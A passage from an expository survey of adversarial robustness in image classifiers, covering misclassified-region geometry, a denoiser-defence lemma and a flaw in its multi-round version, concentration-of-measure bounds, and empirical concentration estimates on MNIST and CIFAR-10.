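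Results from 2026 are still modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to suitable specialised networks within a group, reached 18.23% union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 73.58% on unaltered images and 39.65% on the union, so about a third of the images were classified correctly until at least one of the three attacks altered them.

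These figures are consistent with attacks succeeding on some of the same natural images, since two attacks can reach different errors from the same starting image. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment with L∞ and L1 attacks, average accuracy across the two attacks was 64.1%, close to the 61.1% accuracy when each image had to withstand both. Most images therefore withstood both attacks or neither.

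### Measuring the shape of the reachable parts

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from an image to an error in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their method treats the loss as linear near the image. If the shortest distance to an error, measured along the gradient, is d and the Euclidean budget is ε, a direction leads to an error within the budget only if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least d/ε. The squares of these cosines over perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there are at most (ε/d)² such directions. An attacker with five times the minimum budget has at most 25.

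On MNIST, with a budget of 5, a simple fully connected network had an average of 44.28 successful directions out of 784 possible. Of these, 24.87 also fooled a second network that the attack had not used. Random changes of size 5 within the space spanned by the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so the errors filled most of the space between the directions. For two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, the average was only 15.18 successful directions, of which 2.24 transferred.

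The count depends on both the region and the budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports a similar dependence for PGD attacks confined to random subspaces. If a subspace has a fraction s of the input's dimensions and the budget is ε, success depends almost entirely on ε·s^(1/q), where q is 2 for L2 attacks and 1 for L∞ attacks. An attacker confined to a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs twice the L2 budget, or four times the L∞ budget, for the same success rate. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

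Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Response Surface and Uncertainty Regions*, instead enclosed known errors in boxes. They collected attacked versions of one MNIST image of a 1 that a network gave the same wrong label, and found the range of values each pixel took. In each box, only the pixels with the widest ranges, between 30 and 380 of them, could vary. They sampled 1,000 images from each box and tested them on ten networks that differed only in the random seed used for training.

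The results varied greatly between boxes. In a box built from Carlini-Wagner attacks that changed the label to 2, the attacked network misclassified 92.9% of the samples and the other nine networks misclassified none. In another box, each of the ten networks misclassified at least 92%. In a third, the attacked network classified every sample correctly, although the box was built from its own errors, while some of the other networks misclassified almost every sample. Known errors can therefore be a poor guide to the points around and between them. The published results cover only a few images.

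An ordinary network's scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong label wins by any margin at one point, it also wins at every point close enough to it. Shu and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs occupy regions with fewer dimensions than the input space, which have probability zero under any continuous distribution, but this does not follow for such networks. The boxes are better understood as slices through regions of full dimension, which can have a small but positive probability.

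### Evidence that a list of attacks covers the region

To be useful, a list of attacks only needs to reach the members of M_C within the budget of natural inputs.

If an attack family is small enough, an exhaustive search can show whether any attack in it causes an error on a given image. Tramèr and Boneh tried every rotation and shift on a grid within their limits, so an image that survived had no error on that grid. L∞ attacks allow too many pixel changes for a similar search, so the equivalent evidence is a certificate, which proves that no allowed change causes an error. Separate proofs for rotations and L∞ changes would still not cover combinations of the two.

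Without such proofs, the best evidence comes from testing the list against attacks left off it. Researchers would fix the list, build a defence from it, and then let others attack the defended classifier with new methods and mixtures. If repeated attempts found almost no errors that the listed attacks had missed, the list would probably cover most of the errors attackers can reach. *MultiRobustBench* comes close to this test because none of its 16 classifiers had trained on all the attacks, and all 16 failed.

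The new attacks must include some that do not use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST classifier against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together, and it appeared to withstand gradient-based attacks of all three types. Its first layer had learned to ignore small pixel values, so gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks had no gradient to follow. Attacks that used only the classifier's decisions found errors that the gradient-based attacks had missed, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

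## The proof that a preprocessor shrinks the region, and its assumptions

A denoiser trained on known attacks will probably leave some errors, but it can still help if it corrects others and adds none. Nguyen and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning Approach to Secure Learning*, proved that under these conditions the defended classifier has a strictly smaller misclassified region than the classifier alone. This result is Lemma 1 in that paper and Lemma 3.2 in the later version, which adds Wang as a third author and extends the argument to repeated rounds of attack and defence.

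### The lemma and its proof

Let C be a classifier, A an attack on it and D a preprocessor. The lemma has four conditions:

- Perfect attack: every input that A produces is an error of C, so M_(C,A) ⊂ M_C.
- Non-empty target: A produces at least one input, so M_(C,A) ≠ ∅, where ∅ is the empty set.
- Repair: there is a non-empty set Z ⊂ M_(C,A) on which the defended classifier C∘D gives the correct label.
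- No new errors: C∘D gives the correct label for every input outside M_C.

Nguyen and colleagues call a denoiser that meets the last two conditions "good". The conclusion is that M_(C∘D) ⊊ M_C, so every error of C∘D is also an error of C, and C makes at least one error that C∘D does not.

If an input x lies outside M_C, then C∘D labels it correctly by the no-new-errors condition, so x also lies outside M_(C∘D). Therefore M_(C∘D) ⊆ M_C. To show that the inclusion is proper, let z be any member of Z. It belongs to M_(C,A) and therefore to M_C, but C∘D labels it correctly by the repair condition, so z is not in M_(C∘D).

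The non-empty target condition is redundant, because Z could not have a member if M_(C,A) had none. The perfect attack condition is harmless, because the definition of M_(C,A) already leaves out failed attempts. The symbol ⊂ must mean a proper subset in the conclusion. If it also means that in the conditions, the lemma doesn't apply to an attack that reaches all of M_C, a case that Nguyen and colleagues go on to discuss. The proof also works with ⊆ in the conditions.

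The proof uses only which inputs each classifier gets right. It does not depend on the budget ε, the distribution P, the size of the attacker's changes or the form of the defended classifier. Nguyen and colleagues write that leaving C unchanged allows them to prove the result, but the proof would hold just as well for a retrained classifier that met the same conditions.

### Repaired and newly broken inputs

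A general identity shows how much work each condition does. Any two classifiers divide the inputs into four groups:

| | C∘D is right | C∘D is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C is right | still right | newly broken set, N |
| C is wrong | repaired set, R | still wrong |

The errors of C∘D are the two groups in the right-hand column. With the symbol \ for "without", this gives

M_(C∘D) = (M_C \ R) ∪ N.

The two parts do not overlap, so their probabilities add:

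P(M_(C∘D)) = P(M_C) − P(R) + P(N).

Accuracy rises exactly when P(R) is greater than P(N). The identity needs no assumption about the attack or the preprocessor.

The no-new-errors condition requires N to be empty, which means that C∘D has no errors outside M_C, or M_(C∘D) ⊆ M_C. The first step of the proof therefore restates its own assumption. A single repaired input then makes the inclusion proper. Conversely, if the region is strictly smaller, N is empty and R is not. The conditions are therefore equivalent to the conclusion, except that the lemma also requires the attack to have produced one of the repaired inputs. Anyone who doubts that a particular denoiser shrinks the region has the same reason to doubt that it meets the conditions.

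Nguyen and colleagues describe the proof as resting on ideal assumptions and giving an intuition for how the defence works. It is useful for that because it separates a denoiser's two tasks, enlarging R on attacked images and keeping N small on clean ones. Their training loss should encourage both.

Training encourages this only on the training images, whereas the condition covers every legitimate input that C classifies correctly. The condition failed in the paper's own tests, where accuracy on unaltered digits fell slightly with the denoiser. Even unchanged accuracy would not have proved it, because the denoiser could correct some errors while causing the same number of new ones.

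A better test is to check whether C still correctly classifies each image that it got right before denoising. Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST classifier was right on 9,945 of the 10,000 test images. If a denoiser caused no errors on these, a standard statistical bound would give 95% confidence that it causes errors on less than about 0.03% of the natural inputs that the classifier gets right. The bound would not cover inputs that never occur naturally, which attackers often use.

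Some preprocessors meet the condition on natural inputs by construction. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) proposes one that writes each input as a weighted sum of fixed, mutually perpendicular patterns, keeps the K largest weights and sets the others to zero. If a natural input has at most K non-zero weights, D leaves it unchanged, so C∘D gives it the same label as C.

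A small example shows why this is not enough. Let each input be a pair of numbers (a, b), and let the correct label be "positive" if 2b is greater than a and "negative" otherwise. Suppose that C follows this rule exactly, so M_C is empty, and that one number in every natural input is zero. D keeps the larger number and sets the other to zero. This leaves natural inputs unchanged, so accuracy on them stays at 100%. But D turns (3, 2), which is positive, into (3, 0), which C labels "negative". The defended classifier is wrong at (3, 2), which is only 2 away from the natural input (3, 0). N has probability zero here, but it contains an error that an attacker can exploit.

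### Where the base classifier's errors go

The identity holds for any pair of classifiers. When the second one is C with a preprocessor in front, there is also a direct description of its errors. Suppose that D keeps labels: for every legitimate input x, D(x) is also legitimate and y(D(x)) = y(x). The defended classifier is wrong at x when C(D(x)) ≠ y(x). Because D keeps labels, this is the same as C(D(x)) ≠ y(D(x)), which means that C is wrong at the point D(x). Therefore

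M_(C∘D) = D⁻¹(M_C).

In this preimage form, C and its misclassified region M_C are unchanged, and D determines which inputs are mapped into M_C. R consists of the errors that D moves out of M_C, and N consists of the correctly classified inputs that D moves into it. The no-new-errors condition requires that D never send an input from outside M_C into M_C. The defended classifier makes no errors only if D never outputs a point in M_C.

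Stored images of a given size are finite in number, and on a finite set a label-keeping preprocessor D can satisfy the lemma only if it merges some inputs, which loses information. To see why, suppose that D keeps labels and sends no two images to the same output. Then D only rearranges the images, so the preimage of M_C has exactly as many members as M_C, and the number of errors stays the same. If D also creates no new errors, it sends the images outside M_C to one another and uses up all the outputs there. Every member of M_C must then map to a member of M_C, so D corrects no errors. JPEG compression and denoising both merge inputs. A D that only rearranges images may still raise accuracy by moving errors to rarer images, but it must cause errors on some images that C classified correctly.

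The preimage form also shows that errors at inputs D never produces do no harm. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) deals with a practical version of this problem. Its classifier reads sensor signals, and the preprocessor pads short signals and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. Attack tools can search the rescaled signals directly, but some of the attacks they find may not correspond to any change the attacker is allowed to make to the raw signal. The paper therefore reports accuracy under attack both as the tool measured it and after checking each attack through the deployed preprocessing. The two figures roughly agreed when the attack took the preprocessing into account, but a simple model of the attacker's noise substantially underestimated the classifier's robustness.

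The formula fails when D does not keep labels. If a denoiser turns a badly written 7 into a clear 1, C will read the 1 correctly and the defended classifier will be wrong. With only two labels, C∘D is wrong exactly when D keeps the label and D(x) is in M_C, or D changes the label and D(x) is outside M_C. In the second case, a mistake by C would cancel the mistake by D. With more labels, it would do so only if C happened to give the original label.

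When a preprocessor discards information, changes to the true label are hard to rule out. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a task in which the sign of one feature determines the true label and a second feature almost always matches it. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost always right, and no L∞ change of up to 0.99 alters its prediction. But an attacker can change the true label within that budget while the prediction stays the same. A preprocessor that deleted the first feature would turn many ordinary classifiers into this one. The resulting classifier would look excellent under standard attacks, because they treat the original label as correct even if the true label has changed.

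The preimage form describes only errors at the input itself. An attacker with budget ε succeeds from x if any input x′ within ε of x has an output D(x′) in M_C, so it isn't enough for D(x) to lie outside M_C. When the defender acts first, as in the setting of Moon and colleagues, the attacker changes D(x) directly, so the defender wants D(x) to be correctly labelled and to lie in the ε-robust region of C.

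The two aims coincide for a preprocessor D that never increases the distance between two inputs. Suppose that D preserves labels and that D(x) is outside the exploitable space of C. Then D maps any x′ within ε of x to a point within ε of D(x), where C makes no errors. An attacker starting from x therefore cannot cause an error with a change of at most ε. A preprocessor that can increase distances gives no such guarantee, because a small change to x can produce a large change in D(x).

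### What a smaller region does for robustness

A preprocessor that corrects some misclassified inputs without causing new errors cannot lower robustness, as explained in the section on definitions, but whether it raises robustness depends on where the corrected inputs are.

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and C is wrong on [4, 5], the numbers from 4 to 5 inclusive. A round bracket means that the interval excludes that end point. The budget ε is 0.5, and all numbers from 2 to 6 have the same correct label. The error is 10%. The exploitable space is [3.5, 5.5], which contains 20% of the inputs, so robustness is 0.8.

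Now let D subtract 1.25 from every number in (4.25, 4.75) and leave the rest unchanged. Its outputs for these numbers lie between 3 and 3.5, where C is right, so D corrects the errors in that interval and introduces none. The error halves to 5%. But every number in [3.5, 5.5] is still within 0.5 of one of the two remaining misclassified pieces, so robustness stays at 0.8. If D instead subtracts 1.25 from every number in (4.25, 5], only [4, 4.25] remains wrong, and robustness rises to 0.875.

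| Remaining errors | Error | Exploitable space | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | 10% | [3.5, 5.5] | 0.8 |
| [4, 4.25] and [4.75, 5] | 5% | [3.5, 5.5] | 0.8 |
| [4.5, 5] | 5% | [4, 5.5] | 0.85 |
| [4, 4.25] | 2.5% | [3.5, 4.75] | 0.875 |
| Ten intervals 0.01 wide, centred on 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 | 1% | [0, 10] | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same error but different robustness, because only repairs at the edge of the misclassified region move the attacker's targets farther from the inputs outside it.

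To get from [4, 5] to the region in the last row, a preprocessor would have to repair everything except a strip 0.01 wide around 4.5 and break nine similar strips elsewhere, so this is not shrinkage by inclusion. R then has probability 9.9% and N has probability 0.9%, so the error falls from 10% to 1%. Robustness falls from 0.8 to zero, because each strip exposes everything within 0.5 of it and together they expose the whole line. By accuracy alone, this would be the best preprocessor in the table. Theorem 3.1 of Nguyen and colleagues concerns how much a small region exposes in many dimensions.

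A weaker condition than "no new errors" still gives a guarantee. Every input that C∘D exposes is within ε of an old error or of a newly broken input. So the robustness of C∘D is at least the robustness of C minus the probability that an input lies within ε of N, the set of newly broken inputs. For the nine new strips, that probability is about 90%, one hundred times the probability of the strips, so the guarantee is vacuous. The guarantee is useful only if the newly broken inputs are far from natural ones or close together.

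By the same reasoning, if a preprocessor lowers robustness, N cannot be empty, since without new errors no attack on the defended classifier could reach a misclassified input that was out of reach before. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) analyses what it calls a robustness degradation effect in preprocessing defences, and distinguishes oblivious attacks from "full" ones, which also take the preprocessor into account. An oblivious attack is poorly suited to finding members of N because it searches for errors of C, and C by definition classifies those members correctly, so the attack finds them only by accident, when it fails against C.

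### Several attacks

Nguyen and colleagues extend the lemma to a list of attacks A1 to An by training one denoiser on the outputs of all of them. If the conditions hold for every attack, the defended classifier corrects part of each M_(C,Ai). They conclude that robustness improves steadily as the list grows.

The lemma doesn't show that error falls steadily as the denoiser is trained on more attacks, because it compares each defended classifier with C and not with the one before it. In the interval example, suppose that A1 reaches [4, 4.5) and A2 reaches the rest of [4, 5]. A denoiser trained on A1 alone might repair all of [4, 4.5) and reduce the error to 5%, while one trained on both might repair only [4.2, 4.3] and [4.7, 4.8], leaving an error of 8%. Both denoisers meet the lemma's conditions. The error could not rise if each new denoiser repaired everything that the last one did, but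 the lemma doesn't require this.

Their second claim concerns attacks that together reach every point in M_C. They argue that with enough data and perfect sanitisation, the defended classifier's errors tend towards the empty set, which would make it a perfect classifier. In the notation above, R would equal M_C and N would be empty, so the identity gives an empty misclassified region. The claim is correct, but perfect sanitisation is a very strong assumption. D would have to send every input that C gets wrong to a point where C gives the right label. This requires extracting from the input exactly what C failed to extract, so D would be doing the classification on all those inputs. Nguyen and Sinha acknowledged that the denoiser's capacity limits how well it can sanitise, and that in the worst case it may need infinite capacity.

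C also limits the defence, because the defended classifier can return only labels that C returns for some input. If a digit classifier never returned "9", no preprocessor could make it classify a 9 correctly.

Coverage is just as doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues write that attacks rarely explore all of the misclassified space, which they say is why new attacks have defeated earlier defences. They also report that attacks still succeed against a denoiser trained for only one round.

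### Repeated rounds

To address this, the defender repeats the process. Let C_0 be the original classifier. In round i, the defender attacks the current classifier C_(i−1), adds the results to the attacked images from all earlier rounds, and trains a denoiser D_i on the whole collection. The new classifier is C_i = C∘D_i, with the same C each time. The training data for round i contain i copies of the original images and i sets of attacked ones, so by round five there are ten times as many images as in the original dataset. The extra copies are meant to keep N small, because without them the attacked images would outnumber the originals and accuracy on natural inputs would suffer.

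Lemma 3.3 states that the region shrinks in every round, so that M_(C_n) ⊂ M_(C_(n−1)). It has three conditions for each round i:

- The attack on C_(i−1) produces only errors of C_(i−1).
- The denoiser has "good memory". Let Z_i be the largest subset of M_(C_(i−1),A) that D_i sanitises correctly. Then Z_(i−1) ⊂ Z_i.
- C_i is right on every input outside M_C.

The proof argues that M_(C_n) = M_C \ Z_n. Since Z_n contains Z_(n−1) and more, removing it leaves less.

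The conditions contradict each other. By definition, Z_i lies inside the errors of C_(i−1). But Z_(i−1) is a set of inputs that D_(i−1) sanitised correctly, so C_(i−1) classifies them correctly. No input can be in both sets, so Z_(i−1) can be a subset of Z_i only if Z_(i−1) is empty, that is, only if D_(i−1) repaired nothing. In the interval example, suppose that the first round repairs [4, 4.1). The errors of C_1 then all lie in [4.1, 5], so Z_2 contains none of the numbers repaired in the first round.

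If the inclusion is proper, as the conclusion requires, even three rounds are impossible, because the third round's condition implies that Z_2 is empty and the second round's condition implies that it is not.

The mistake is in a definition and is easily fixed by measuring every repair against the original classifier. Let Z_i be the set of all inputs in M_C that C_i classifies correctly, which is the repaired set R for the preprocessor D_i. If no C_i makes new errors, the identity gives M_(C_i) = M_C \ Z_i for every round. If Z_(i−1) is also a proper subset of Z_i, then M_(C_i) is a proper subset of M_(C_(i−1)), and the lemma holds. The change also justifies the equation in the proof, which requires Z_n to include every repaired input, not just those the latest attack found.

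With this definition, good memory and the conclusion are again the same statement, since the repaired set grows exactly when the remainder shrinks. A version closer to the paper's purpose would assume less, requiring only that D_i keeps all earlier repairs, creates no new errors, and corrects at least one error that the attack found in C_(i−1). That error cannot be an earlier repair, because C_(i−1) gets it wrong, so the repaired set must grow.

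Even then, a region can shrink in every round without coming close to vanishing. If the first round repairs a quarter of [4, 5], the second an eighth, the third a sixteenth and so on, the error falls every time but never goes below 5%. On a finite set of images, a region that keeps shrinking must eventually become empty, but MNIST has so many possible images that this could take far more rounds than any computer could run.

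Attacks that make very small changes pose this problem in practice. Suppose each round repairs a layer 0.01 wide at each end of [4, 5]. The first round raises robustness from 0.8 to 0.802. After fifty rounds, only 4.5 is still misclassified. The error is then zero, but robustness is 0.9, since every number from 4 to 5 is within 0.5 of 4.5. Nguyen and colleagues mention that practical attacks might never find a single misclassified point in a continuous space, even though it counts in the definition of robustness.

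Nguyen and colleagues describe the defence more cautiously in the version published in the proceedings of GameSec 2018, a conference on decision and game theory for security. In the abstract of the 2017 draft, they announced a formal demonstration that the defence aims to increase robustness. In the published abstract, they instead report that they found the learned denoiser effective against high-perturbation attacks. For low-perturbation attacks, they use a different method, which adds random noise to the classifier's scores at run time to shift its boundary. This method changes how C produces its answers, so the preimage form does not apply to it, and Lemma 3.2 would apply only if the noisy classifier made no new errors.

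### The assumptions one by one

The table lists the assumptions behind each result. A counterexample can refute most of them, but testing can confirm few, because they apply to all legitimate inputs and a test covers only a sample.

| Assumption | Content | Can it be tested? | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Every input in X has one correct label | In part: people can label a sample, but may disagree | M_C, R and N have no clear meaning |
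| Perfect attack | A produces only errors of C | Yes, by running C on the outputs, if their correct labels are known | Nothing, once the defender discards the failures |
| Repair | C∘D corrects at least one error that A finds | Yes, one example proves it | The region may stay the same |
| No new errors | N is empty | One example refutes it; a test set bounds its probability on natural inputs only | The region may grow, and both accuracy and robustness may fall |
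| Label-keeping (preimage form) | D(x) is legitimate and has the same correct label as x | In part: people can compare inputs and outputs | D can cause errors even where C makes none |
| Repairs that free natural inputs (for higher robustness) | For some natural inputs of positive probability, D corrects every error within ε | Only with certificates or an exhaustive search | Error falls but robustness stays the same |
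| Good memory (repeated rounds) | D_i corrects everything that D_(i−1) corrected | On stored attacked images, not on the inputs around them | A later round may undo earlier repairs |
| Full coverage (perfect classifier) | The attacks together reach all of M_C | No, though a new successful attack on C refutes it | Errors remain that the denoiser has had no training on |
| Perfect sanitisation (perfect classifier) | D sends every input to a point where C gives the correct label | One failure refutes it | Errors remain even on known attacks |

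## How much a small misclassified region exposes in many dimensions

In the last row of the interval example, errors with a total probability of 1% exposed every input. Theorem 3.1 of Nguyen and colleagues gives conditions under which high accuracy guarantees high robustness. Other theorems show that for some distributions of inputs, no classifier can avoid this kind of exposure.

### When accuracy guarantees robustness

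The theorem assumes that the distribution P has a density p, that the set X of legitimate inputs has volume 1, and that d is a distance on X. A separate dissimilarity measure limits the attacker to a budget of ε. There are three conditions:

- Dissimilarity grows with distance: the dissimilarity of x and x′ is at least T·d(x, x′) for some T > 0.
- Errors lie where inputs are rare: p(x) ≤ v for every x in M_C.
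- The density changes gradually: |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ K·d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

If the accuracy of C is 1 − a, its robustness is then at least

1 − (a + v + Kε/T).

To prove this, split the exploitable space into the errors, which have probability a, and the correctly classified inputs around them. Let x be one of those correctly classified inputs. Some error x′ has a dissimilarity of at most ε from x, so the first condition puts it within a distance of ε/T. The density is at most v at x′ and can rise by at most Kε/T on the way to x, so p(x) ≤ v + Kε/T. The inputs around the errors fill a volume of at most 1, so their total probability is also at most v + Kε/T. Adding a gives the result. (If errors come arbitrarily close to the budget without reaching it, the same argument works with a slightly larger ε.)

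With a = v = 0.01, K = 1, T = 1 and ε = 0.05, robustness is at least 93%. The average density over a volume of 1 is 1, so the guarantee is useful only if v is far below 1. The second condition also makes the accuracy almost redundant, because a region with volume at most 1 and density at most v has probability at most v.

Nguyen and colleagues regard the first two conditions as natural but doubt the third. They expect classifiers to do badly where training data are scarce. If such a region borders one where inputs are common, an attacker can push those inputs into it. They add that high-dimensional data probably have many pockets of zero density, which would make abrupt changes normal.

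A short calculation supports their doubt. Let d and the dissimilarity both be the Euclidean distance, so T = 1, and let each of the n values in a picture run from 0 to 1. Two pictures are then at most √n apart, and changing every value by 1/255 moves a picture by √n/255. For the guarantee to be non-trivial at that budget, K·√n/255 must be less than 1. The density therefore varies by less than 255 across X. Its average is 1, so it is always below 256.

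Natural photographs would then have to fill at least 1/256 of the volume of all legitimate pictures. That is hard to believe because legitimate pictures include every grainy or oddly lit version that people can still recognise. As a crude model, suppose natural photographs used 99% of the range that legitimate pictures allow for each value, independently of the other values. For a picture with 146,523 values, they would fill about 1/10^640 of the volume.

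The second condition can fail too. If all inputs are equally likely, the density is 1 everywhere, so there is no sparse region where errors would do little harm. Then v = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Concentration of measure

Many high-dimensional distributions have a property called concentration of measure, which means that any region whose probability is not tiny lies close to almost all inputs. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that no classifier with a noticeable error rate can be robust on such a distribution.

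The argument uses the concentration function α. If a set has probability at least one half and every input within ε of it is added, α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside. When the error rate μ = P(M_C) is greater than α(ε), more than half of all inputs are exposed. Suppose instead that the exploitable space has probability at most one half. The set S of unexposed inputs then has probability at least one half, so enlarging S by ε leaves out at most α(ε). Since this is less than μ, the enlarged set must contain an error. But an error within ε of a member of S would expose that member, which is a contradiction. With an additional budget of ε₂, the same property shows that all but at most α(ε₂) of inputs are exposed.

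This proof uses only one fact about the classifier, its error rate. The paper lists many distributions with a rapidly falling α, including the uniform distributions on a high-dimensional sphere and cube. The list also includes any product distribution, in which the n coordinates of an input are independent, with distance measured by the number of coordinates that differ. For product distributions, an older inequality that the paper cites shows that the exploitable space has probability at least 1 − e^(−ε²/n)/μ. With 10,000 coordinates and a 1% error rate, changing 231 coordinates is enough to expose at least half of all inputs.

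### The hypercube and the Gaussian

Exact results come from isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the sets that grow least when all points within a given distance are added. Diochnos and colleagues applied one to strings of n bits, all equally likely. Among sets of a given probability, the ones that grow least are Hamming balls, which contain the strings within a fixed number of bits of some centre. An error region therefore exposes at least as many strings as a Hamming ball of the same probability.

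A random string of n = 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The strings with about 4,884 or fewer ones form a ball centred on the all-zeros string and make up 1% of the total. If a classifier gets exactly these strings wrong, an attacker who may flip 117 bits can reach one of them from any string with up to about 5,000 ones, which is half of all strings. For large n, an error rate of 1% becomes an exposure of 50% after about 1.17√n flips and of 99% after about 2.34√n. Direct calculations for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 gave nearly the same multiples. The bounds that Diochnos and colleagues prove for every n are looser, at 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

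Two random strings of 10,000 bits differ in about 5,000 places, so 117 flips is a relatively small change. The flips may still change the string's correct label, which the error-region test used in the bound allows.

For inputs with a Gaussian distribution, the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary. Let the coordinates be independent with standard deviation σ, and let ε be a Euclidean budget. Then

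P(E_(C,ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula is easy to check for a half-space. If C is wrong whenever the first coordinate is more than 2.33σ below its mean, its error rate is 1%. An attacker with budget ε can bring in every input whose first coordinate is up to ε above that threshold. With ε = 2.33σ, the threshold moves to the mean and half of all inputs are exposed.

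The dimension does not appear in this formula, but it affects how small the change is relative to the distance between inputs. Two random inputs with n coordinates are typically σ√(2n) apart, or about 540σ when n is 146,523. A change of 2.33σ is less than half a percent of that distance.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the formula to Gaussians with correlated coordinates and to other distances, including L∞. Both extensions weaken the bound in cases that matter for images. With independent coordinates, the L∞ bound has the same form, and an error region that depends on a single coordinate attains it. An attacker would have to be able to move each coordinate by 2.33σ, more than it typically varies, before such a region with 1% probability exposed half of the inputs, so an attacker limited to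 small changes in every coordinate gains very little.

If the coordinates are correlated and distance is Euclidean, σ is the standard deviation along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a few directions account for much of the variation between images. A region at one extreme of such a direction grows slowly with distance, so a classifier whose errors all lay there could still be robust.

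### The price of a smaller region

The bounds hold for every classifier, so they hold for C∘D whatever the preprocessor D does. If a defence shrinks the misclassified region to a fraction μ of the 10,000-bit strings, exposing half of all strings takes −Φ⁻¹(μ)·√n/2 flips, by the large-n formula of Diochnos and colleagues.

| Error rate μ | Flips that always suffice to expose half of all strings |
|---|---|
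| 10% | 65 |
| 1% | 117 |
| 0.1% | 155 |
| One in a million | 238 |
| One in a billion | 300 |

Suppose a preprocessor repairs nine tenths of the errors of a classifier with a 1% error rate and breaks nothing. This would be an excellent result by the standard of the previous section, but it raises the limit only from 117 flips to 155, about a third. Doubling the limit from 117 would require cutting the 1% error rate by a factor of about 6,000. Even at one error in a billion, changing 3% of the bits is enough.

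The table also gives the best case for the defence, because it assumes that the remaining errors form a ball. There is no reason to expect a preprocessor to leave them in that shape, and if they are scattered, fewer flips are enough to reach one. On such a distribution, no preprocessor can remove the errors near most natural inputs while any noticeable error rate remains.

### Are images concentrated?

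Whether images are concentrated is an empirical question. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies it by searching for a set of images that has at least a given probability, such as 5%, and gains as little probability as possible when enlarged by the budget. The set does not have to be the error region of any existing classifier.

Searching all possible sets is impossible, so they considered only sets of a simple form. For L∞ budgets, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that the estimate converges to the true minimum as the number of boxes and the number of images grow together. With a finite number of each, any set the search finds gives only an upper limit on the minimum, because a better set may exist.

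On CIFAR-10, a search found a region containing 5.94% of the test images that grew to contain 18.13% when enlarged by a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 12.70% on unaltered images and 52.96% under attack. When the search had to match that classifier's error rate on unaltered images, it found a region containing 14.22% of the images that grew to contain 29.21%. Concentration alone therefore can't explain why the trained classifier did so badly under attack.

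On MNIST, the gap was smaller. With a budget of 0.3, the trained classifier's error rose from 1.20% to 10.70% under attack, and the best region found grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the classifier was close to the robustness limit for that dataset.

Later estimates do not support this. Prescott and colleagues searched over half-spaces instead of boxes, trying directions in which the images vary a lot. The table shows the probability that a test image falls in the best region from each search, before and after the region is enlarged.

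| Dataset and L∞ budget | Boxes: before → after | Half-spaces: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

A test on artificial data suggests why the two searches differ so much. For independent Gaussian coordinates with ε = σ, the formula gives an exact lower bound: a 5% error region must grow to at least 25.95%. The half-space search found a region that grew to 26.37%, while the best region the box search found grew to 89.75%. Much of the growth in the first set of estimates therefore came from the shape of the regions the search allowed. The regions in the right-hand column barely grow, so the true minimum can't be much above the error rate.

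The figures for bit strings therefore do not apply to these image datasets at these perturbation sizes. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with a 5% error rate and over 93% robustness at 8/255 is geometrically possible, and a preprocessor could in principle produce one. However, nobody has shown how to train a classifier with such an error region. Prescott and colleagues construct theirs from the ground truth, so that it gives the correct label outside the half-space and a wrong one inside it. They note that it may not be learnable.

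An error region of this kind would also be very odd, because it would contain, say, the 5% of images that score lowest on some weighted sum of pixel values, including images that are easy for any ordinary classifier. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to sets of images whose labels are sufficiently uncertain, which are more like the mistakes that real classifiers make. This restriction cannot lower the minimum, so the resulting limits on robustness are at least as strict as those from an unrestricted search.

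### Finding an error that exists

The theorems so far prove only that errors exist near most inputs. An attacker still has to find one, and random search is very unlikely to succeed. In the bit-string example, suppose a string has exactly 5,000 1s and the errors are the strings with at most 4,884. The attacker must turn at least 116 of the 1s into 0s. If the attacker flips 117 randomly chosen bits, the result is an error only if all of them are 1s, which has a probability of less than 1 in 2^117.

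For this particular region the solution is obvious, but the attacker may not know what shape the region has. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, gave an attack that works for a region of any shape. It needs three things:

- The inputs follow a product distribution, so that their n coordinates are independent.
- The attacker can draw fresh random inputs from that distribution.
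- The attacker can test whether any given input belongs to the target region.

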